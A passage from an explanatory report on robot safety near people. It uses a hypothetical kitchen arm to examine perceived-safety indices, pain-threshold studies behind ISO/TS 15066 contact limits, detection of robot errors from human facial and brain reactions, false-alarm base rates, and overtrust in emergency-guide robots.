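*Integrating Perceptions*, which studied a medical evacuation robot, comes closer to connecting feelings with physical measurements. Its 61 participants, mostly students, acted either as bystanders or as casualties whom the robot approached and carried away. After each of six trials, they rated how safe they had felt. A camera recorded the robot's distance and speed during the trials.

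The researchers compared the ratings with a safety index that runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For a robot that is approaching someone, the formula is:

index = [(d − v² / 2A − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

Here d is the distance in metres, v is the approach speed, and A is the robot's maximum braking. The term v² / 2A is the robot's stopping distance. The other two numbers come from research on personal space, where distances under 0.46 metres count as intimate and those over 3.7 metres as public.

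The exponent ρ is specific to each participant, and the researchers chose the value that brought the index closest to that person's ratings. A low ρ means that the person tolerates a robot at close range. The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres away, is approaching at 0.75 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.28 metres to stop, so the term in square brackets is about 0.39. The index is 0.76 for a typical casualty and 0.40 for a typical bystander, although the robot moves the same way in both cases.

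This makes the index easy to misread. The paper reports that the casualties' average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and concludes that they felt less safe with repeated exposure. But their own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 between the first and second trials. The researchers fitted one ρ to each person, so the index probably fell because the robot came closer or moved faster in the second trial. The ratings are better evidence of how the casualties felt, and they suggest that people got used to the robot.

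Even after the fitting, the index correlated with people's overall safety ratings at only about 0.45 to 0.51. So distance and speed, adjusted for the person, explain roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in how safe people felt.

Distance and speed affect the risk of a collision, but neither this study nor Molan and colleagues measured how likely a collision was or how hard it would have been. Neither study therefore tests whether people's scores track the physical risk of injury. A researcher could test this by having people rate a range of movements by the kitchen arm, then repeating the movements against a dummy hand with force sensors. The scale's questions about physical vulnerability would suit this test because they ask how likely and how severe an injury might be.

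### What heart rate and skin conductance add

Some researchers also record the body's response. *Integrating Perceptions* mentions heart rate variability and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat even slightly, as objective correlates of perceived safety. The main advantage is that a sensor can show which second of a handover startled someone, whereas people filling in a questionnaire sum up the whole session afterwards. People also can't easily change their skin conductance to please the researcher.

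Fear, excitement and physical effort can produce similar signals, so researchers usually still need to ask people what they felt. Although the sensor is objective, it measures the person and not the robot.

### How researchers measure pain thresholds

Pain studies replace the robot with a machine that applies a known force. The University of Mainz carried out a large early study for Germany's accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the researchers tested 100 people three times at each of 29 points on the body. A small square plunger with rounded edges pressed on the skin with steadily increasing force, and the volunteer pushed a button when it began to hurt.

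From 2015 to 2019 the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ran further tests with a medical team from Magdeburg. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the procedure for clamping, in which a robot traps a body part and squeezes it:

1. Straps and vacuum cushions hold the body part still. The volunteer wears a sleep mask and headphones that play nature sounds, which makes it harder to tense up in advance.
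2. The volunteer holds down a switch, and an operator turns a crank that pushes a probe into the skin.
3. When the feeling of pressure turns into slight pain, the volunteer presses the switch all the way, and the probe springs back at once.

To find the pain threshold for impacts, researchers swing a pendulum into the body part, a little faster each time, until the volunteer says "stop". The threshold must lie between the last two blows, so the researchers record the midpoint.

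In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) analysed about 29,000 results from 112 people. They used two probes because the shape of a contact changes how much it hurts. A hard aluminium block with a face 14 millimetres square represented the semi-sharp parts of a robot, and a foam pad 30 millimetres across represented the blunt parts. None of the tests caused even a slight injury. The doctors had ruled out one location, the neck muscle, because a blow there could disturb nearby nerves that control vital functions.

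A South Korean study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022), also measured how much pain people could bear after it began. Forty men in their twenties pressed a button when the clamping began to hurt. The machine then kept squeezing until they could no longer bear it or felt that continuing might injure them.

### What the 75th percentile means

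People report pain at very different forces. In the Fraunhofer tests, when the aluminium block struck the back of the non-dominant hand, the 79 recorded thresholds ranged from 24 to 195 newtons, with a median of 85. (One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.)

A safety limit has to be a single number, so someone must choose a point in that range. Behrens and Pliske followed the convention of the existing guidance and used the 75th percentile, which was 114 newtons. Three quarters of the recorded pain thresholds were below that value, so a blow of that force would hurt about three people in four.

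The 75th percentile of pain thresholds makes more sense as a limit on injury. Behrens and colleagues cite initial findings that blunt contact causes bruising or swelling only at about three times the force that starts to hurt. The 75th percentile should therefore still be below the point of injury for most people, though not necessarily for the most sensitive.

A stricter percentile would lower the limit a lot. Behrens and colleagues found that a log-logistic curve fitted most of their data best. If M is the median threshold, then under this curve:

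share of people in pain at force F = 1 / (1 + (M / F)^α)

A median of 85 newtons and a 75th percentile of 114 give an α of about 3.75. The force that would hurt only 5% of people is then about 39 newtons, roughly a third of the limit at the 75th percentile.

### How the results became limits

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people without a fence. One of the methods it allows is power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch someone as long as the contact stays below a limit for that part of the body. The limit is a pressure for semi-sharp contacts and a total force for blunt ones, because a given force hurts more when it acts on a small area.

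The pressure limits for clamping came from the Mainz study. The force limits, which Behrens and colleagues describe as preliminary, came from a survey of older literature. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later Korean study, the committee set the limits for impacts by simply doubling the clamping limits.

Later studies have cast doubt on the pressure limits. The Fraunhofer team tested a control group of 11 people with the same type of machine and plunger as in Mainz. The table compares the ISO/TS 15066 pressure limits with the 75th percentile of pain onset in that control group and in Han and colleagues' trial, all in newtons per square centimetre.

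| Body location | ISO/TS 15066 | Fraunhofer control group | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 61 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 39 |
| Palm (non-dominant hand) | 260 | 67 | 88 |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 190 | 175 | 148 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 78 | 71 |

If the later studies are right, the Mainz figures are fairly close for the back of the hand but about three times too high for soft areas such as the thigh. The Fraunhofer tests give good reason to think they are right. People in those tests consistently tolerated more force in a brief impact than in a slow squeeze, so the limit for clamping the thigh should be lower than the threshold for an impact there. But the Mainz-based clamping limit is 250, while the Fraunhofer impact threshold is only 160.

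The Mainz and Fraunhofer pressure results probably differ because of how the researchers measured or calculated pressure, rather than because of the volunteers. The results were much closer when Behrens and Pliske compared total force instead. In both studies the pressure-sensing film didn't cover the whole face of the plunger, so software had to estimate the missing values. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check their own estimates but ran out of money to finish it.

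Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended that future standards use their lower pressure figures. The ISO force limits may also be too high to prevent pain. At 28 of the 29 body locations in Han and colleagues' trial, at least three quarters of the men felt pain before the force reached the limit.

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) puts the contact limits in an annex labelled "informative", so they are guidance and not requirements in themselves. The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool, the object it handles and the task, can count as collaborative. This change is sensible for the kitchen arm, which is a very different hazard holding a knife than holding a ladle.

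### From a force limit to a speed

A developer can't program a robot to hit people with no more than 114 newtons, because the force depends on what happens during the collision. The robot can control its speed, however, so ISO/TS 15066 converts the force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a mass on a spring. The example below uses the same physics but takes its numbers from Behrens and Pliske's measurements, so the result illustrates the method and is not the standard's own limit.

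Suppose the kitchen arm strikes the back of a hand that can't move out of the way, like the strapped hands in the pendulum tests. The arm's energy of motion, ½mv², goes into squashing the flesh. A spring of stiffness k that is squashed by a distance x stores ½kx² and pushes back with a force F = kx. Setting the two energies equal gives:

v = F / √(k × m)

In the impact tests with the aluminium block, the average pain threshold on the back of the non-dominant hand was 87.9 newtons, and the block sank in by an average of 6.4 millimetres. Dividing the force by the depth gives a stiffness of about 13,700 newtons per metre. The example uses the two pendulum weights, 5.8 and 16.2 kilograms, as the moving mass.

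| Moving mass | Force limit | Share of people in pain at that force | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 kg | 114 N | 75% | 0.40 m/s |
| 5.8 kg | 39 N | 5% | 0.14 m/s |
| 16.2 kg | 114 N | 75% | 0.24 m/s |
| 16.2 kg | 39 N | 5% | 0.08 m/s |

The arm would take 2.5 seconds to cross a one-metre worktop at 0.40 metres per second, and more than 12 seconds at 0.08. At the slower speed, most people would probably find it easier to fetch the ladle themselves. This trade-off is why the choice of percentile matters so much to manufacturers.

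The spring model is crude because, as Behrens and colleagues point out, real flesh stiffens as it is squashed and absorbs some energy. A hand that is free to move would also be pushed aside, which reduces the force on it, so the arm could go faster. The robot's surface matters too. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a pendulum of about 13 kilograms struck the thighs of 37 men standing freely. The forces were higher than in the Fraunhofer tests at the same speed, although the Fraunhofer volunteers' thighs were strapped in place. With everything else equal, the spring model would predict lower forces on thighs that are free to move, so the different impactors and the men's posture probably outweighed that effect. Developers therefore need to measure the actual robot's contact forces as well as calculate them.

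### Why pain reports became limits and comfort ratings did not

Pain is at least as subjective as comfort, so the difference must lie in how researchers collect the reports. When a volunteer presses the switch to report pain, a sensor has recorded the force to within about 2%, and engineers can test a robot against that force. Someone who gives Spot a score of 2.37 may be reacting to its speed, its size, the noise of its feet and the safety briefing all at once, and the score doesn't correspond to any setting on the robot.

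The pain tests also have a clear endpoint, the moment when pressure becomes pain. Researchers train each volunteer to notice that moment, and they can repeat the test. Behrens and colleagues cite evidence that one person's threshold varies far less between sessions than thresholds vary between people. Answers on a six-point scale have no such endpoint, because one person may rate as 2 what another rates as 4.

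The most important difference between pain and comfort is that pain from blunt contact has a known, if rough, relation to injury, while comfort has none. This pain normally starts well before any damage, so a limit based on it leaves a margin.

That margin is also the main reason to be wary of relaxing the limits. Han and colleagues propose using maximum bearable pain instead of pain onset, so that robots can work faster. For the back of the non-dominant hand, this would raise the 75th percentile from 96 to 460 newtons. That is nearly five times pain onset, well beyond the threefold increase at which other researchers have found bruising or swelling. Only a few of Han and colleagues' volunteers had redness or bruises afterwards, and none needed hospital treatment. But the paper is inconsistent about severity: according to the text, no skin reaction reached grade 3 on its scale, but the caption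 to its example photographs lists several at that grade.

Researchers could also give comfort ratings a measured stimulus and a clear endpoint by having the kitchen arm approach a volunteer slightly faster each time until the volunteer says "stop". The resulting speed limit for comfort could help a manufacturer meet the European requirement to minimise operators' psychological stress, but it wouldn't show that the arm injures fewer people below that speed.

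### Who volunteered, and what sharp tools change

The pain limits come from a narrow group of people. Han and colleagues tested only men in their twenties, and the Korean impact study also tested only men, because too few women applied. The Fraunhofer tests included women and covered people of working age, but doctors excluded anyone whose health might cause complications or distort the results. Women's and men's thresholds differed in some parts of the body, and Behrens and colleagues calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male.

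This is less of a problem in a factory than in a home. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces where the operators are working adults, and excludes consumer products and healthcare. The kitchen arm's owner may have a toddler, or a grandmother whose skin tears easily. The owner may also have diabetes, which can damage nerves and dull the sense of touch, so pain may come only after an injury. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes from their study.

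The tests also cover only certain parts of the body. The 29 locations include the forehead and the temple but not the eyes or the throat. Behrens and colleagues add that pain thresholds can vary a lot within a small area, so strictly speaking each limit holds only for the exact spot they tested. The Korean impact study left out the hand because its bones might break, yet the hand is what the kitchen arm is most likely to hit.

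The limits in ISO/TS 15066 were never meant for knives or other sharp shapes, which the specification does not allow on the surface of a robot that may touch people. The Fraunhofer plunger had a contact area of 1.96 square centimetres, about four times the area that the researchers regard as sharp. A blade does much of its damage by sliding, but the plunger pushed straight into the skin, and the clamping machine couldn't record sideways forces.

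Researchers can't solve this by repeating the tests with a knife. The method is safe only because pain comes well before injury, so the volunteer has time to say "stop". With a blade, a volunteer might already be cut when they first report pain. Evidence about knives has to come from tests without volunteers, such as Kirschner's drop tests on animal tissue. For the kitchen arm, the pain limits can help show that a bump from its empty gripper is unlikely to injure a healthy adult, but they can't justify letting the arm touch someone with the knife at any speed.

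## Faces, words and movements as signs of robot error

Questionnaires and pain tests depend on a researcher asking questions. When a kitchen robot arm offers its owner a knife blade-first, no researcher will be there to ask, but the owner may still gasp, swear or pull a hand back. Some researchers want robots to detect these reactions and treat them as a sign that something has gone wrong, an approach they call using people as sensors.

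Using people's reactions to detect robot errors is attractive because developers don't have to list every possible fault beforehand. A program that checks whether the gripper has closed can find only that kind of fault, whereas a person may react to a dropped ladle, the wrong ladle or a ladle that arrives too fast. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) extended the idea to bystanders, who are near the robot but aren't interacting with it.

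Reactions can also reveal errors that people would not report. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) quotes one participant who felt uncomfortable telling a robot that it had done something wrong. Another hadn't planned to report a mistake because the robot might not be able to fix it.

In this research, an error is any departure from what the robot's designers or users expect. Most errors, such as failing to load a coffee capsule, are not hazards. None of the studies below measured how often people were harmed.

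### From a recording to an alarm

Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, describe a competition to detect the mistakes of talking robots. The data came from 42 people who spent nearly 16 hours in conversation with a social robot or a voice assistant. The organisers' own system shows how the processing usually works:

1. A camera films the person's face, and a microphone records the conversation.
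2. Software turns the recording into numbers. Some describe small facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, and others describe the position of the head, the sound of the voice and the words.
3. The system cuts this stream into three-second windows, with a new one starting every half second.
4. A model trained on other people's recordings decides whether each window contains an error.
5. The organisers compare the alarms with a list of known errors, which two people compiled by watching the videos. An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps with an error, give or take a second.

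The first of the two lists had 414 errors in which the robot did not behave as designed, for example when it interrupted the user. The second had 224 moments when a user broke in to correct the robot. This list therefore leaves out any error that the user let pass, and Cao and colleagues note that users did not react to every error on the first list.

The organisers tested the system on 20 sessions with five people it had not encountered before. It caught 39.54% of the errors on the first list, with 163 false alarms, and 29.03% of those on the second, with 97 false alarms. From the published scores, this works out at about 34 of 86 errors and 9 of 31. Only about one alarm in six was real for the first list, and one in twelve for the second. Two teams entered the competition and did better than this system.

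On the second list, the system's accuracy across all windows was 97%, but only 3.33% of windows contained such an error, so a program that never raised an alarm would also have scored about 97%.

### A coffee robot in a university corridor

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, tested the idea outside the laboratory. For about three weeks, their robot arm made coffee in a university corridor with no experimenter present. The data cover 49 people and 39 interactions, 13 of them with groups. The robot made 43 errors. Some were planned, such as not putting a cup under the machine, and others surprised the researchers too.

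People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. They took an average of 18.81 seconds to react, counted from when a person could first have recognised the error. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, so a few very slow reactions probably pulled the average up and many people reacted much sooner.

The 97.67% is less useful than it looks, because people also smile, talk and lean in when nothing is wrong:

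| Sign | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns have different denominators, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. The first column counts errors, and the initial reaction to an error lasted about 9 seconds. The second counts whole interactions, which lasted more than five minutes on average and left far more time for a smile. People may well have smiled more per minute around errors, but an alarm triggered by every smile would still have gone off needlessly in at least 62% of interactions.

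Grimaces and shocked expressions distinguish errors from normal robot behaviour much better. Nobody grimaced outside an error, although with only 39 interactions, the true share containing a grimace without an error could still be as high as 7%. But these signs are rare. Even if nobody showed both at the same error, together they would cover only 19 of the 43 errors.

Physical help is a clear sign of trouble, but it is also hazardous because it puts people's hands in the robot's workspace. The coffee robot had a camera that paused it whenever a hand came too close. If the kitchen arm fumbled a knife, its owner might instinctively reach for the knife. Helping also caused some of the coffee robot's errors, because the robot couldn't recognise what people had done.

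Some participants mistook three correct behaviours for errors: gripping a cup tightly, picking up two cups at once and pulling hard on the capsule dispenser. The robot took two cups so that the hot drink would be easier to hold. A developer who relied on reactions alone might have removed the second cup and given people cups that were too hot. A kitchen arm that grips a knife by the blade to offer the handle might easily cause the same misunderstanding.

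Reactions also depend on whether people are alone or in a group. Groups spoke roughly 69 sentences per interaction, compared with roughly 3 for people on their own. Groups gave some detail about what had gone wrong for 96% of errors, and people alone did so for 15%. Groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, which software would have to separate from the descriptions of the error.

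Attention was another difficulty. People used their phones in 38% of interactions and filmed the robot in 44%, and a raised phone can hide the face from a camera. Of the seven people who came back for more coffee, three reacted because an earlier error did not happen again, and three began to walk away or look at something else while the robot worked. A household robot repeats the same jobs for years, so its owner's attention will probably fade further.

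### Noticing a mistake without showing it

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite result. Forty people each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each utterance, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. They marked 27.2% of the 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

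The researchers then trained models to predict the button presses from silent video of people's faces. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mistake than to a randomly chosen good exchange. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model got 0.48. The method could detect obvious expressions, though, reaching 0.78 on short clips in which people looked either plainly confused or neutral.

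Human raters didn't do much better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound. On average they recognised 50% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 41% of the good exchanges. Overall they were right 56% of the time, although someone who answered "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. They agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance.

### Why the two studies disagree

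Part of the explanation is the kind of error. When a coffee robot drops a capsule, everyone can see it and somebody may go without coffee, whereas saying too much about a recipe has little consequence. Janssens and colleagues also suggest that the button may have changed people's behaviour, because someone who can press it to report a mistake has less reason to frown at the robot.

The studies also differ in who decided what an error was. In the corridor study, coders marked both the errors and the reactions in the videos, so they knew where to look for a reaction. In the recipe study, the users decided, and they could object to things no outsider would notice, such as advice they had already heard.

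The coffee study counted almost anything as a reaction, including a word, a step or a smile. The recipe study's models used only the face and head. Its raters saw a little more of the person but still had no sound.

The studies differ most in where they started. Stiber and colleagues started from known errors and looked for reactions, which gives a miss rate but no false alarm rate. A customer who grinned throughout would have counted as reacting to every error. Janssens and colleagues started from the recordings and tried to work out which contained an error, as a detector in a real kitchen would have to.

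For the kitchen arm, the coffee study is probably the better guide to obvious physical faults, such as a blade pointing at a hand. The recipe study is a reason for caution about milder faults, because an owner may find the handovers slightly too fast every day without showing it.

### New people and changing emotions

A better sensor might help. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neckband with two infrared cameras that film the chin and cheeks from below, so the cameras still capture the face when the wearer turns away. Participants watched 30 short videos, 20 of which showed a person or a robot failing. For people not in its training data, the best neckband model distinguished reactions to failure from neutral moments with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% using an ordinary camera and standard face-tracking software. Always answering "neutral" would have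 scored about 58%.

Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the model trained on 5% of the wearer's own data. This suggests that people's expressions differ a good deal and that a household robot could learn its owner's. But the researchers chose the 5% at random, so training and test moments could come from the same person's reaction to the same video. A fault the owner had never seen would be a harder test. The researchers also left out 5 of the 30 participants because of poor data, including two whose large earrings interfered with the images.

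Ordinary webcams make the task harder still. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) gave competitors raw video of 45 people watching clips, most of which showed a failure. The organisers' baseline model had to detect from a viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure. It used the type of network that had performed well in the original bystander study, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 50.4%. This measure gives equal weight to failures and non-failures. The model mostly predicted "failure" because 87% of the recordings belonged to that class. Three teams submitted models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition.

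The emotions also change with experience. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency drugs and equipment. The cart told 41 people, 12 of them health professionals, which drawer held the item they needed. An operator secretly controlled it and introduced four kinds of failure: an incomplete instruction, a three-second delay, a failure to understand the request, and directions to the wrong drawer. Participants later named their main emotion in each trial.

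After failures, people most often reported confusion (31%). After successes, they most often reported surprise (also 31%), perhaps because most trials failed and they had stopped expecting the crash cart to work. Surprise at the cart therefore tended to indicate success, whereas a shocked face at the coffee robot usually indicated an error. Confusion was most common in the first trial and then declined, while frustration grew. A detector trained on first encounters could therefore rely on the wrong emotion in later ones.

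The strength of a reaction is also a poor guide to the seriousness of an error. All four kinds of failure had a median rating of 4 on a five-point scale of unpleasantness. In a real emergency, opening the wrong drawer could do far more harm than a three-second pause. Nothing was at stake in these trials, though, and in the laboratory version the drawers held things like pencils and batteries.

### Signals from the brain

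Some researchers record the brain's response instead of facial expressions. When people perceive an error, electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic change in voltage, usually within half a second. This change, called an error-related potential, occurs whether or not the person intends to respond.

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles, all based on laboratory work. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. High mental workload weakened the signal in one study, and boredom weakened it in another. Both are likely in a kitchen, where the owner may be following a recipe or waiting for the arm to finish.

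Other experiments show how the signal could be used. People in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* directed a real robot with gestures while a computer detected their error signals live. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, Kim and Kirchner (2023) looked for the signal when people could only feel the error, through a robotic brace that moved their arm, which is closer to feeling a knife slip during a handover.

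*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) used brain signals to train a robot's policy. The feedback was simulated from earlier recordings of 12 people, so nobody was reacting to the robot being trained.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, experimenters made the robot err in 20% to 35% of trials. This saves time, but it also makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be with a robot that errs rarely enough to be sold.

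Suppose the kitchen arm makes an error in 5% of handovers, and a detector catches 90% of these errors but gives a false alarm in 10% of good handovers. In 1,000 handovers there are 50 errors, and the detector catches 45. It also gives 95 false alarms in the 950 good handovers. Of the 140 alarms, only 45, or about 32%, are real.

In general, if e is the share of handovers with an error, d the share of errors that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate:

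share of alarms that are real = (e × d) / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

The next table applies this to 100,000 handovers, using the same detector each time.

| Handovers with an error | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in many experiments | 27,000 | 7,000 | 79% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 9,999 | 0.09% |

The last row has the same error rate as the arm's weak grip. Even if people reacted to 90% of dropped knives, there would be more than 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

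A robot can filter out false alarms by checking with the person. Stiber and colleagues built such a system for their laboratory experiment, in which a robot arm helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. The system flagged a possible error if more than half of the last four seconds of facial movement looked like a reaction, or if the person said something that suggested one. If the robot had also moved within the past three seconds, the system paused it and asked a neutral question, such as whether everything was going according to plan.

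Fourteen people used this system, and it detected every error they noticed. Facial expressions and unprompted remarks led to 38.5% of the detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task, and participants reported the rest themselves. They responded well even to unnecessary questions, and some thought the questions made the robot seem more aware.

That goodwill might not last beyond a single session. The kitchen arm raised 140 alarms in 1,000 handovers, so the owner would have to answer a question about once every seven handovers. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), an early trial of using vision-language models to read emotions, found that reading people well did not automatically restore trust after a failure.

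### What no reaction means

Stiber and colleagues' perfect detection rate covers only errors that participants said they saw. The study's rules also excluded anyone who reported that the robot made no errors. This is reasonable when testing how well a system detects reactions, but the people who don't notice an error matter most for safety because they won't pull their hand away.

Video of thousands of calm faces is not evidence that the kitchen arm's grip is firm, because a weak grip looks the same as a firm one until the knife slips. Counting dropped knives would give as much information about the grip.

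When people can see a hazard, the absence of a reaction is some evidence that no error occurred. In the example where 5% of handovers contain an error, the detector flags nothing in 860 of 1,000 handovers, and 5 of those 860 contain an error. The chance of an error is therefore about 0.6% when the detector flags nothing, compared with 5% overall.

Detecting errors from people's reactions depends on people paying attention. If the owner looks at a phone during 40% of handovers and never reacts during those, the detector catches only 54% of errors. With the same false alarm rate, the chance that an unflagged handover contained an error rises to about 2.6%. A developer should therefore record whether the person was watching, and treat a handover that nobody watched as missing data.

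### Too late to prevent, useful for review

People usually react after the error. *REPAIR-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting failed robot responses, accounts for this in its labels by treating the end of the failed response as the earliest point when the user's behaviour can reasonably be expected to change.

Detection then takes more time. In Stiber and colleagues' laboratory study, the system took an average of 7.7 seconds to detect an assembly error from a face or a remark, and 5.4 seconds to detect a packing error. By comparison, a knife falling from a 90-centimetre worktop reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds. Brain signals are faster, but they too begin only after the person perceives the error, and detection in one study of simulated emergencies worked best with a quarter of a second of data.

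A late reaction can still limit the damage when one error leads to another. The coffee robot once dropped a capsule, carried on as if loading it and then brewed plain water. Of the 22 errors that the robot did not immediately recover from, people reacted again to 14 as the consequences appeared. If the kitchen arm dropped a knife and kept moving, a shout might come in time to prevent a second accident.

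Some researchers hope to read people's faces before anything goes wrong. For another part of their competition, Parreira and colleagues used recordings of 29 people watching videos that stopped just before the outcome. The baseline model predicted from each face whether the viewer expected a bad outcome, with an AUC of 0.564, only a little better than guessing. The labels recorded viewers' predictions rather than actual outcomes, so even a perfect model would detect only what viewers expected.

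Reactions are more useful for finding errors afterwards. Suppose the developer films the kitchen arm's 1,000 handovers with the owner's consent. A reviewer who watches only the 140 that set off the detector will find 45 of the 50 errors. The 95 false alarms take some time to watch but don't interrupt anyone's cooking. Each clip should start a minute or more before the reaction, since some people at the coffee robot reacted very late. It should also include sound, because people sometimes describe what went wrong. One coffee drinker remarked that the robot had "bonked a camera", a collision that the robot's own log might not contain.

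The reviewer also needs to check some of the handovers that nobody reacted to. Of these 860 handovers, 5 contain an error that the detector missed. A random sample of 100 has only about a 46% chance of including at least one of the 5, so finding no errors in the sample would be weak evidence that the detector had caught them all.

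## When people accept unsafe behaviour

A person who doesn't react to a fault may have missed it. But people also go along with robots they have just seen fail, so their approval is not a sign of safety. Training on human approval can also produce behaviour that looks right only from the camera's position, and approval of that behaviour is not a sign of safety either.

### Following a robot that has just failed

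Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known example, a mock fire in an office building. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and on some trips it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. Once the volunteers had closed the conference room door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had come in by.

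*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the original paper, reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly minutes before. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people usually leave a building by the door they entered, so habit alone does not explain the result.

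Everyone followed the robot whether it had guided them well or badly, so seeing someone follow it was no evidence that it was a good guide. The groups were small, however. With 13 out of 13 people following, the true share who would follow a robot that had failed could be as low as about 79%.

The team then tested more obvious faults on 16 other people, in groups of five or six. In one version the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World gives the totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed, 11 of these 16 must have followed a robot with an obvious fault. People declined to follow only when the robot made errors during the emergency itself.

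These people may not have trusted the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. According to Wagner's slides, they also gave the emergency low scores for realism, and few noticed the exit sign, so some may never have chosen between the robot and the sign.

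Why people accept unsafe behaviour matters less in assessing the kitchen arm than it would in psychology, because a guest who takes a knife blade-first out of politeness can be cut as badly as one who trusts the robot. But politeness towards an experimenter would disappear at home, so the 100% figure shouldn't be applied to households.

### Why virtual fires gave a different result

In a computer simulation, people did become less willing to use a robot after it failed. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online workers find their way out of a virtual building twice, choosing each time whether to use a guide robot. In the emergency version, they had 60 seconds to escape. Of the 30 people whose robot had led them straight to the exit the first time, 29 chose it again, compared with 31 of the 60 whose robot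 had taken a long detour or stopped short of the exit. Choosing the robot again was therefore some evidence that it had guided well, nearly doubling the odds that it had.

In another version, the workers stood to lose a $1 bonus instead of their virtual lives. This time 42 of the 60 chose the failed robot again, but 20 of those 42 did not say that they trusted it. Many were just curious. A developer who took repeat use as a sign of trust would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

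*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel real danger may be more willing to hand responsibility to a robot, but the low realism scores in the mock fire count against this explanation. The instructions may matter more. Robinette and colleagues told their online workers that about half of people survived without a robot and that those with a bad guide usually did not survive. This gave the workers a clear alternative, while the volunteers in the mock fire had to think of one themselves.

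The simulations also used only failures that people could recognise. In pilot tests, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others didn't realise that a robot driving repeatedly into a wall had failed. The researchers dropped these faults from the experiment, which was sensible for a study of lost trust, but the results therefore don't cover faults that people overlook.

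Other people's behaviour can matter more than the robot's record. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested 480 people in a simulated office. When a robot led the way, 75% followed one that had made no mistakes and 60% followed one that had. When a virtual crowd ran in the other direction, those figures fell to 45% and 12%. Someone alone with a robot in a kitchen can't use other people's behaviour as a sign that the robot might be wrong.

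Nobody appears to have repeated the smoke test with the same design. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran a physical evacuation with 14 people for *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), but they used it to predict how evacuees move.

### Attentive robots and bad advice

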